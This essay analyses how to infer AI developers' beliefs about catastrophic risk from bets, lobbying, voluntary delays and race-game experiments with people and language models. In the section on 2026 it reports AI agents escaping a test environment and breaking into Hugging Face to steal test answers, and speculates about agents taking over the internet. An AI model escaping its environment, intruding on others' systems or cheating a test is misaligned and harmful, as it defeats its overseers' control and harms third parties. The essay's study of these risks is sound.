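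Economists often measure beliefs with bets. If someone will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, she seems to think the chance of rain is 30 percent. This assumes that $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, which is close enough to true for rain.

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) gives an example in which the same decision could reflect very different beliefs. A disease has paralysed a man, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within a year. The most she would pay for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover is $10,000. If money is equally useful to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she might hardly enjoy money if he stayed paralysed. If a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her after his recovery, the same decision means she gives him a 10 percent chance.

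Further bets of this kind can't show which explanation is right. We predict exactly the same bets if we raise the probability she gives to one outcome and lower the value of money to her in that outcome by the same factor, and do the reverse for the other outcome. Leonard Savage, who founded the standard theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

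Bets reveal beliefs only if an extra dollar is worth the same in every outcome. They can do so even when an outcome is terrible, as long as money is just as useful in it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, draws on work by Jacques Drèze, by Edi Karni, and by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane to show that economists have to assume this condition because they can't confirm it from the bets themselves.

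### Nobody collects on extinction

In one of Baccelli's examples, a man's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him. He therefore won't pay a cent for a bet that pays out if she dies, so an economist using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible.

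Human extinction would make money worthless. A developer who thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone should refuse to buy a ticket that pays a million dollars if humanity goes extinct, and so should a developer who thinks it has no chance. Both should be glad to sell that ticket for a dollar, since they would never have to pay.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy has the same problem. A common scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a forecaster less the further her forecast is from what happens. Tsakas shows that she no longer does best by reporting her true belief when money is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other. She can enjoy her reward only if humanity survives, so she does best to put the chance of extinction at zero, whatever she believes. A catastrophe with survivors would distort her report less, but still a lot. If money were a tenth as useful afterwards,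 a forecaster who believed the risk was 10 percent would do best to report about 1 percent.

A bet on extinction could instead pay the worried person up front, while money is still useful. A sceptic gives her $100 today, and she repays $150 in ten years if people are still alive. If she discounts future money by 3 percent a year, she should accept only if she puts the chance of extinction above about 10 percent. But if she discounts it by 5 percent, she should accept even if she sees no danger, so accepting the bet could reflect either fear of extinction or impatience.

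Tsakas has a cleverer way to find out what the paralysed man's wife believes. Suppose he enters a trial that gives him an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets about it can show what she believes. Suppose they show that she puts the chance he got the drug at 80 percent if he recovers and 40 percent if he doesn't. These average to the known 50 percent only if she gives him a 25 percent chance of recovery overall. She thinks a fifth of that chance, or 5 percentage points, comes from recovering on the placebo. Since he has a 50 percent chance of getting the placebo, she must give him a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug.

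Tsakas compares this method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. But the method requires paying the respondent for an honest answer whichever outcome occurs, which nobody can do if the outcome is extinction.

### Asking people, and other ways round

Asking people what they believe avoids the problem of payment. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should ask people for probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. But people lose nothing by giving a wrong answer. According to Baccelli, economists turned to bets partly to find the beliefs people are ready to act on. A developer might also want to sound worried to a regulator and calm to an investor.

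We could also ask the developer how large a gain it would want before accepting an agreed 1 percent risk of catastrophe. This follows Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, in which the question supplies the probabilities so that the answer depends only on values. If the developer says it would want a gain of 1, it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100. If it also takes real steps for any gain above 0.2, it must think they add a risk of only 0.2 percent. Baccelli argues that we can't identify beliefs in every case without asking some questions about imaginary choices like this one. But a developer that wants to look responsible can exaggerate its answer here too.

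Drèze's approach uses real choices that affect how likely the outcome is. AI developers make such choices whenever they spend money on safety. If a developer will pay up to 0.1 to remove 1 percentage point of risk, it counts a loss of 10, and we can again work out its belief from the steps it takes. This needs no bet on extinction, but it does need the developer and the observer to agree on how much risk the safety measure removes. Without that agreement, a developer that spends little on safety might care little about catastrophe or just think the measure is useless. (Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes the common view that beliefs can be identified only when people have this kind of influence.)

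People can also bet on warning events, such as an AI system escaping from its developer's control within two years without killing anyone. The winner could still spend the money, but the bets would not show how likely people think such an event is to lead to catastrophe. Two developers might both give the escape a 30 percent chance, while one thinks such escapes would lead to catastrophe half the time and the other thinks they almost never would. These bets also don't cover a catastrophe that comes without warning.

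Developers also have a stake in warning events. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, points out that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. An AI company might bet on an accident as insurance, because an accident would hurt its business. If money would be twice as useful to the company after an accident, and it thought the chance of one was 30 percent, it would bet as if the chance were 46 percent. Tsakas's method could in principle correct for this, since the company would still want money after the accident.

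### Did Wall Street know?

Another approach is to look at what people do in private, when they alone bear the losses if they are wrong. Bénabou cites the best example, a study of managers who packaged American mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis. Many of the loans went to people who couldn't repay. The managers might have known a crash was coming but taken their bonuses anyway, or they might have believed in the housing market themselves.

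Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the managers' own homes. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so a manager who expected prices to collapse would have had a strong reason to protect his own wealth, whatever his employer paid him to do. The strongest sign that managers foresaw the crash would be selling homes before it. A weaker sign would be not buying more, which requires no skill at predicting when prices will fall.

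Cheng and colleagues selected 400 middle managers from the registration list for the mortgage securities industry's largest conference, in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and had also enjoyed rising pay, while the lawyers represented well-off people generally. The researchers used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. They set aside first homes, because people often buy those when they start a family, and focused on second homes and moves to more expensive homes.

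| Per 100 homeowners | Year | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either other group in all three years, and there is no sign that they were getting out of the market. In 2005 they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The gap was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, although that comparison involves only 52 people. Over the whole period, trading homes instead of keeping the ones they had in 2000 cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts.

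Cheng and colleagues also checked other explanations. The managers' incomes had risen quickly, so they might have bought bigger homes to enjoy while knowing that prices would fall. But if they had expected the boom to end, they should have spent cautiously relative to their incomes. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, similar to the analysts' increase from 2.9 to 3.1 times. The managers also didn't borrow an unusually large share of the price, as they might have done to pass more of the risk to the lender.

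The evidence that the managers were unusually optimistic is weaker than the evidence that they didn't foresee the crash. Their adjusted lead over the analysts in buying second homes was almost as large in 2002, before the peak years of the bubble, so people in that business may just have liked buying them. The 2005 gap with the lawyers could also be due to chance. Once prices began to fall, the managers, many of whom had lost their jobs, sold somewhat more often than the others, contrary to Bénabou's earlier summary that they sold more slowly.

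### A wrong belief may not be the cause

The housing study shows what the managers believed, but not what they would have done at work if they had known better. Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble* suggests asking whether a manager with perfect foresight would have made the same decisions. He would almost certainly have made different decisions about his own home. But a manager who learned in 2005 that a crash was coming might have sold his house and gone on packaging loans until the bonuses stopped. In that case, correcting his wrong belief wouldn't have changed his conduct at work.

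The managers could also have known that many of the loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall everywhere. Cheng and colleagues tested the managers' beliefs about the housing market as a whole. They couldn't isolate beliefs about the market for risky loans, because the managers weren't risky borrowers themselves. They also couldn't see all of the managers' investments, so some managers may have hedged in other ways, though betting against house prices was difficult at the time.

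Incentives may also explain why the people in these jobs were optimists. In a shorter account of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggest that some firms may prefer optimists because they cost less to motivate. A firm doesn't have to pay someone much to sell a product he already thinks is safe. Bad incentives can also change the beliefs of people already in the job. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict managers who failed to see the crash coming. If a firm would replace any manager who learned the truth with another optimist, informing its managers better wouldn't make it safer.

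In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) put more of the blame on beliefs. They use twelve facts about the mortgage market to argue against the popular story that insiders deceived ignorant borrowers and investors. In their view, most people acted sensibly given their expectations for house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. They don't think the mortgage market's structure explains this optimism any better than it explains the Dutch tulip bubble of the 1600s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that regulators still shouldn't have let ordinary families bet several times their wealth on a market they couldn't understand.

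If nobody knows how to prevent such mistakes, it makes sense to limit the damage they do. According to VHFA, Vermont's housing finance agency, Foote and colleagues recommend that lenders be able to survive a 20 percent fall in house prices. Banks can do that by holding enough capital, but no reserves would protect an AI developer against human extinction.

### The same test for AI developers

A similar study of AI might compare engineers at the leading AI companies with software engineers of the same age and pay elsewhere. But it would be hard to find an equivalent of the house. An engineer who foresees extinction can't escape it by selling something, whereas a manager who foresaw a 30 percent fall in house prices could save $300,000 by selling a million-dollar home.

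An AI engineer's decision to keep her company shares, for example, doesn't show how likely she thinks human extinction is. Suppose the shares will be worth $200 in ten years if humanity survives, and the same money in a bank would be worth $150. The shares are the better choice whether she thinks the chance of survival is 99 percent or 50 percent, because extinction would wipe out both.

We can also infer little from an engineer's decision to keep her job at an AI company. If resigning would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and she values her own life at $20 million, the added safety is worth only $20 to her. Staying could therefore be in her self-interest even if she is almost certain that AI will kill her.

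Fear of extinction should affect how people weigh the present against the future. Someone who expects a 2 percent chance of extinction every year has about as much reason to spend her savings as someone who discounts the future by an extra 2 percentage points a year. But people's discount rates differ by at least that much, so a researcher would need a large sample to detect the effect. A worse problem is that an engineer who expects AI to make everyone rich also has little reason to save for retirement, so low pension savings among AI engineers could reflect either belief.

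Preparing for disaster shows some fear, but only of disasters that the preparations might help someone survive. A founder who builds a bunker may be worried about a pandemic or a war, but has no reason to build one against a superintelligence that they expect to kill everybody, including people in bunkers.

Private conduct, such as how a developer gambles with its own cash, may be more useful for separating costs to others from risk tolerance. If the developer is careful when a failure would hurt only itself but careless when a failure would mostly hurt the public, costs to others are probably part of the explanation. If it takes similar gambles in both cases, it probably just tolerates a lot of risk. The comparison works only if the developer understands both risks equally well, and a company that knows its own finances may know much less about catastrophe.

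### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test is to change one possible cause and see whether the developer behaves differently. For instance, someone could ask a developer for its risk estimate, privately show it new evidence of danger, then ask again and see whether it slows down. If the developer keeps going and its estimate hasn't changed, the evidence may not have persuaded it. If its estimate has risen to what the evidence supports and it still keeps going, its earlier wrong belief alone doesn't explain its conduct.

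Public evidence makes a worse test because rivals see it too. They might slow down, so the developer would lose less by slowing down too, or they might see a chance to overtake it. Either way, the evidence would change how much the developer gains from speed as well as its belief about the risk.

Making the developer pay for harm to others may correct its belief about the risk as well as change its incentives, as in Bénabou's model of denial. Comparing its risk estimates from before and after the change would again help separate the two effects.

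A developer that doesn't react to either change alone may still have both problems. The fourth developer in the earlier example stopped only when it had the right belief and also counted the whole loss. It would therefore be better to test the two changes together as well, and to measure the smallest gain for which the developer would take the step. For the fourth developer, that gain is 0.32 with no correction, 0.8 with either correction alone and 2 with both, so measuring it would show the effect of even a single correction.

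In practice, few people can run such tests. Cheng and colleagues had 400 managers and two comparison groups of the same size, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. These developers watch each other closely, so a change to one soon affects the others. When one slows down, there may be no similar, unaffected developer to show what the first would have done otherwise.

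## What AI developers' words and choices show, and what experiments add

Nobody can rerun the AI race with one thing about a developer changed, so the evidence on why developers might take too much risk is indirect. Developers have published risk estimates, asked governments for limits and slowed some of their own work, and each of these fits some explanations better than others. Researchers have also had people, and more recently language models, play simple race games.

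### How high do developers put the risk?

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* collects older estimates from people who lead AI development. The most recent figure comes from a post on X by Anthropic's head of alignment science, quoted in full in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). The table lists these figures alongside those from the surveys discussed earlier.

| Whose estimate | Date | Event | Chance |
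|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 or earlier | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 or earlier | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (Kauk) | Reported in 2026 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
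| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Mid-2026 | By 2100, AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Amodei's range is for a disaster for civilisation, which might not kill everyone, so his estimate for extinction could be much lower. The deadlines also differ, and reports can get them wrong. Shendruk quotes "within the next decade" and then writes of a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

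Even so, the developers' figures aren't low compared with the others. If these leaders underestimate the danger, most AI researchers probably do too. The figures also count against the simplest version of misperceived risk, in which the people building AI haven't noticed that it might be dangerous.

Shendruk objects that such numbers rest on no data. This is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a fact about the world, but someone can still believe a poor estimate. The lack of data also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to the estimate of a contractor building his first bridge, who puts the chance of unexpected obstacles at 20 percent at worst. He has no record to base this on, so they suspect he is admitting to some risk without wanting to worry anyone. A sceptic could conclude from the same lack of data that the danger is imaginary.

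A bigger limitation is that the published estimates may leave out the developers who see the least danger. Two of the three figures from developers come from Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI. If the most optimistic developer sets the pace, its estimate matters most, but a developer that sees little danger has little reason to publish one.

Developers' public statements may also differ from their beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some leaders don't feel the danger they talk about. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If so, their public estimates may be lower than their real ones. Coxon is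 only one witness, though, and had just quit in protest.

Some insiders have instead judged the immediate danger, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before its next step. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). His statement makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's leaders have simply missed the danger. But because he wrote "much longer", they could agree with him and still think the next step is safe enough.

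### Does a careful company add to the danger?

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices could make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His view is compatible with a high estimate of the overall risk. If the risk is 2 percent when everyone is careful and 38 percent when they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall risk is 20 percent.

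Amodei founded Anthropic because he thought a careful company could make the whole industry safer. It would publish its safety methods for others to copy, and competitors would adopt its good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and believes such a company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

He thinks Anthropic's existence reduces the risk of catastrophe, so his value for added risk in the decision rule is negative. Someone who believes this could put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, count every death, have an ordinary tolerance for risk, and still build AI. So the belief to check is that Anthropic reduces the risk.

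Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose he believes that Anthropic's example lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points and that its effect on the field's pace raises it by 2, so the company reduces risk overall. If the example is only half as effective as he thinks, it lowers the risk by 1.5 points, and the company increases the total risk by half a point.

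A small error in estimating either effect could therefore reverse the conclusion, and Anthropic's leaders have strong reasons to want the favourable answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Outsiders could check part of this. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from groups such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, the same kind of access as employees. He compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine the company's training process as well as its finished models, and report incidents. The company has since begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. If the evaluators found a danger that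 the company had dismissed, that would be good evidence that it had misjudged the risk. But they can't tell from inside Anthropic whether its competitors would be more reckless without it.

### Barnett's lobbying test

In his 2025 argument with Shulman, Matthew Barnett proposed a test of whether competition forces developers to go faster than they want. If it does, he argued, they would support measures that slow everyone down, even while moving as fast as they can themselves. As far as he knew, no AI company was lobbying for such measures. He concluded that developers might not want a much slower pace even if they all slowed down together.

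On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped write it, and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

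The statement is weak evidence that developers want to go slower. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as saying that society may need "the option to buy time". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they didn't want a pause. A developer that thought the danger was small could sign such a statement as an easy precaution.

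Amodei's later proposals went further. In September he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes it hard to coordinate. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. In November Amodei proposed adding legal speed limits on using AI to improve AI.

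So at least one leading developer now does what Barnett thought a developer trapped in a race would do, and the heads of its main competitors have endorsed the general idea. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This roughly matches Shulman's prediction that developers would want extra time for safety work but oppose an indefinite ban.

### How much does passing the test show?

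In the earlier example, three developers would each lose 10 in a catastrophe. Each can take a step that adds 1 percentage point of risk and brings that developer 0.05 in new value, plus 0.35 in business taken from the others. If all three take the step, the business they take from each other cancels out, so each gains only the 0.05 and expects to lose 0.30 from the added risk. All three should therefore support a ban on the step, even though each would take it if there were no ban.

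Now suppose the developers think each step adds only 0.2 points of risk, a fifth of the true amount. Each then expects to lose 0.06 if all three take the step, which is still more than 0.05, so they would support the ban. They would oppose it only if they thought each step added less than about 0.17 points. So lobbying for a common limit is evidence that competition matters, but developers who lobby may still be badly wrong about the risk.

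The test also can't show whether developers care about the public. Like the merged company in the earlier example, they might weigh only their own losses, so a limit they agree to could still be far too loose for everyone else.

Some of Anthropic's requests also reflect its values. Heck asked the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. A developer that only wanted AI to progress more slowly would welcome fewer chips going to anyone. Wanting fewer to go to China in particular suggests that Anthropic also cares who wins, whether because its leaders fear an authoritarian victory or because they don't want more competitors.

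### Why 2026 and not 2025?

If competition had been the only problem, developers would presumably have asked for common limits in 2025 too. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, they were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

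Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable group of such agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few of his claims about danger include a date, so this one is useful. But he says only that it could happen, so if it doesn't, it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong.

Barnett could therefore have been right in 2025 and wrong a year later. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that developers who came to believe the danger had risen would start asking for limits even if the competition between them hadn't changed. On this reading, a developer must see the danger before it wants a common rule, and competition explains why it would slow down less on its own than under such a rule.

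Politics may also explain Amodei's November proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that they came shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, when new AI laws had become more likely. A company that expects regulation has a reason to propose its own version, whatever it thinks of the danger. But this can't explain everything Amodei said that year, because he was already telling governments in a June essay that they had to set their "slow and rickety policy apparatus" in motion.

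### Would a limit protect the leaders?

Critics think the leading companies want limits because these would protect them from competition. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, say the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is a ruse.

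In the example, suppose the ban on the faster step would also keep out a newcomer that would otherwise take 0.10 of business from each of the three developers. Each developer would then gain more from the ban than the 0.05 it gives up, even if it thought the step was perfectly safe.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer that feared catastrophe but had to keep up with its rivals would support a rule that slows everyone and leaves the leader in front. So would a developer that wanted to protect its commercial lead, and critics can take Amodei's words as an admission of that motive.

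Altman and Elon Musk both backed the proposal, which is evidence against Palihapitiya's version of the charge. If pacing mainly protected Anthropic's lead, its competitors should have objected. (Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk has a stake in its success.) But Altman's and Musk's support is consistent with the broader complaint that pacing would protect all the leading companies from newcomers.

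Many people who would gain less from such protection also want to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. This is evidence that the companies' worries are sincere, but not that the rules they propose are right.

A better test would be whether a leader supports limits that would make it lose its lead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the company in front stops at a certain distance beyond the safety threshold and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the company behind keeps racing. A leader that follows this strategy cares about the danger enough to let its rival draw level. A leader that supports only rules under which every company keeps its place might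 be acting out of concern about the danger or out of self-interest.

### When developers slow down alone

Voluntary delays are better evidence than statements, which developers can make without giving anything up. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In August, according to Berkowitz, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

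These delays resemble the experiment of showing a developer new evidence of danger and seeing whether it slows down. OpenAI did, which suggests that it had thought its systems were safer than they were. But the breach also gave OpenAI other possible reasons to slow down. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so carrying on could have led to legal trouble and a damaged reputation. Nolan also reports that some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level of danger at which OpenAI had promised to pause. OpenAI could have paused because it was afraid, because it would have been held responsible for another accident, or because it wanted to keep its promise.

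Anthropic's delays are more revealing because the company also said how long it thinks everyone should wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

A developer with no competitors would have no reason to wait 14 days itself but propose 60 to 90 days for everyone. If it thought 14 days were enough for safety, it would propose 14 days. Competition explains the gap, because waiting alone lets rivals get ahead and removes only part of the danger. The 14 days could still be too short because Anthropic underestimates the risk or doesn't count the harm to the public. The gap could also exist because the 60 to 90 days might be a starting point for negotiation, and Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps.

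*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers another measure, which Parekh describes as a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of Anthropic's next model. In Gan's model, a company that is level with two rivals loses about 2.75 percent of everything it hopes to have if it delays by a month, so it would lose about 3.8 percent in six weeks. If these numbers applied to Anthropic, it would accept the delay only if it thought this would reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 3.8 percentage points. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic sees little danger.

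The real delay may have cost much less, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime and one model's training is only part of its research. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, although other things could have moved the price that morning.

### A race between people

Experiments can control conditions that real developers can't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people to play a repeated game. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

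Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reproduced the game for language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* and set out its payoffs. In each round, a player who chooses Safe earns 1 if the other player also chooses Safe and 0.6 if the other chooses Unsafe. A player who chooses Unsafe earns 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and if the players are level, each gets 50.

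Each Unsafe choice also raises a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would have a risk of half the maximum. The winner, or both players if they tie, then face that risk, and a setback wipes out everything they have earned. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the earnings from each round.

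The race lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, players who always make the same choice can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 percent, the best choice is to match the other player. Even at 90 percent, choosing Unsafe against an Unsafe rival is slightly better than choosing Safe and losing for certain.

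Players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes mutual safety fragile. A single Unsafe round is enough to beat someone who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that single round carries a risk of only 10 percent.

In a test they had planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between how people played at 60 and 90 percent. In both versions, people who stick to one choice do best by matching their rival, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers also measured each person's risk tolerance by having them choose between gambles, but it didn't significantly predict who played Unsafe.

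They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Being ahead reduced Unsafe play after both players had chosen Safe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slight increase in Unsafe play. These analyses were exploratory and done after the planned ones had found nothing, so another experiment should test the results before anyone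 relies on them.

### What the game leaves out

The results support the idea that people take risks in response to rivals. They also count against the idea that differences in risk tolerance explain most differences in conduct, at least among ordinary people playing for modest stakes. Founders of AI companies may be much less cautious than anyone in the sample. Choices between small gambles are also weak evidence of what someone thinks of human extinction, or whether they would mind if AI replaced us.

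The experiment can't test misperceived risk, because the researchers told the participants how large the risk was. It also can't test what happens when the danger falls on others, because a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. A player who loses the race is safe from setbacks, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the losers too.

Every participant also had a rival and played for a prize of the same size. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment didn't vary it. To measure its effect, they would have to compare races with large and small prizes, or have some people play alone.

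In a fuller experiment, one player's setback could wipe out both players' earnings, and researchers could tell only some participants the true risk. They could then compare participants who had wrong beliefs with those who knew the risk but didn't have to pay for the harm to others.

### A race between language models

Language models are much cheaper to experiment on than people. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same game, as well as versions with three to five players. They also varied the executive each model was told to play. Some executives had one of six levels of risk tolerance. Others believed either that companies do better through mutual restraint or that they do better only at each other's expense.

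A model may not understand the game it is playing, so changing one cause at a time may not be as ideal an experiment as it looks. Pham and colleagues tested models' understanding first, with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their payoffs. Doing the arithmetic for them could change how they played, and so could relabelling the two choices, which should make no difference to a player who understands the game.

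The models also had no typical way of playing. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often but respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how people who run AI companies would respond, and telling a model that its executive is cautious doesn't give it a cautious person's preferences. Pham and colleagues treat the descriptions as instructions, not as measured traits.

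Unsafe play didn't steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew from three to five. A steady trend wouldn't have isolated the effect of extra competitors anyway, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 a round in a five-player race. If a model played Unsafe more often in the larger race, either the extra rivals or that loss could be the reason.

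## Sharing evidence about the danger

Suppose three developers each think a faster step adds a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe, and then all see convincing evidence that it adds 2 percent. The step would bring each developer a gain of 1, and a catastrophe would cause a total loss of 100. The first developer counts the whole loss, so its expected loss rises from 0.2 to 2 and it stops. The second counts only the tenth of the loss that it would bear itself, so its expected loss rises from 0.02 to 0.2 and it goes ahead. The third counts everyone's losses but values them at only 10 in total, so its expected loss is the same as the second's and it also goes ahead.

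The evidence corrected all three developers' beliefs but changed only one developer's decision. A lone developer stops if the corrected risk is above its private cutoff, which is its gain divided by the loss it counts. The cutoff is 1 percent for the first developer and 10 percent for the other two. Evidence of a 12 percent risk would have stopped all three, without making the second care more about other people or changing the third's unusual values. The developer from the earlier example that welcomed AI successors counted a loss of only 5, so it would stop only if the risk were above 20 percent. A developer that saw no loss in being replaced would continue whatever the risk.

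### One developer that the evidence can't stop

In a race, a developer's cutoff also depends on its rival. Suppose the first developer would lose 3 in business if it refused the step and a rival took it. The step is then worth 4 to the first developer instead of 1, so its cutoff rises from 1 to 4 percent. At a risk of 2 percent, it takes the step only if it expects the rival to take it.

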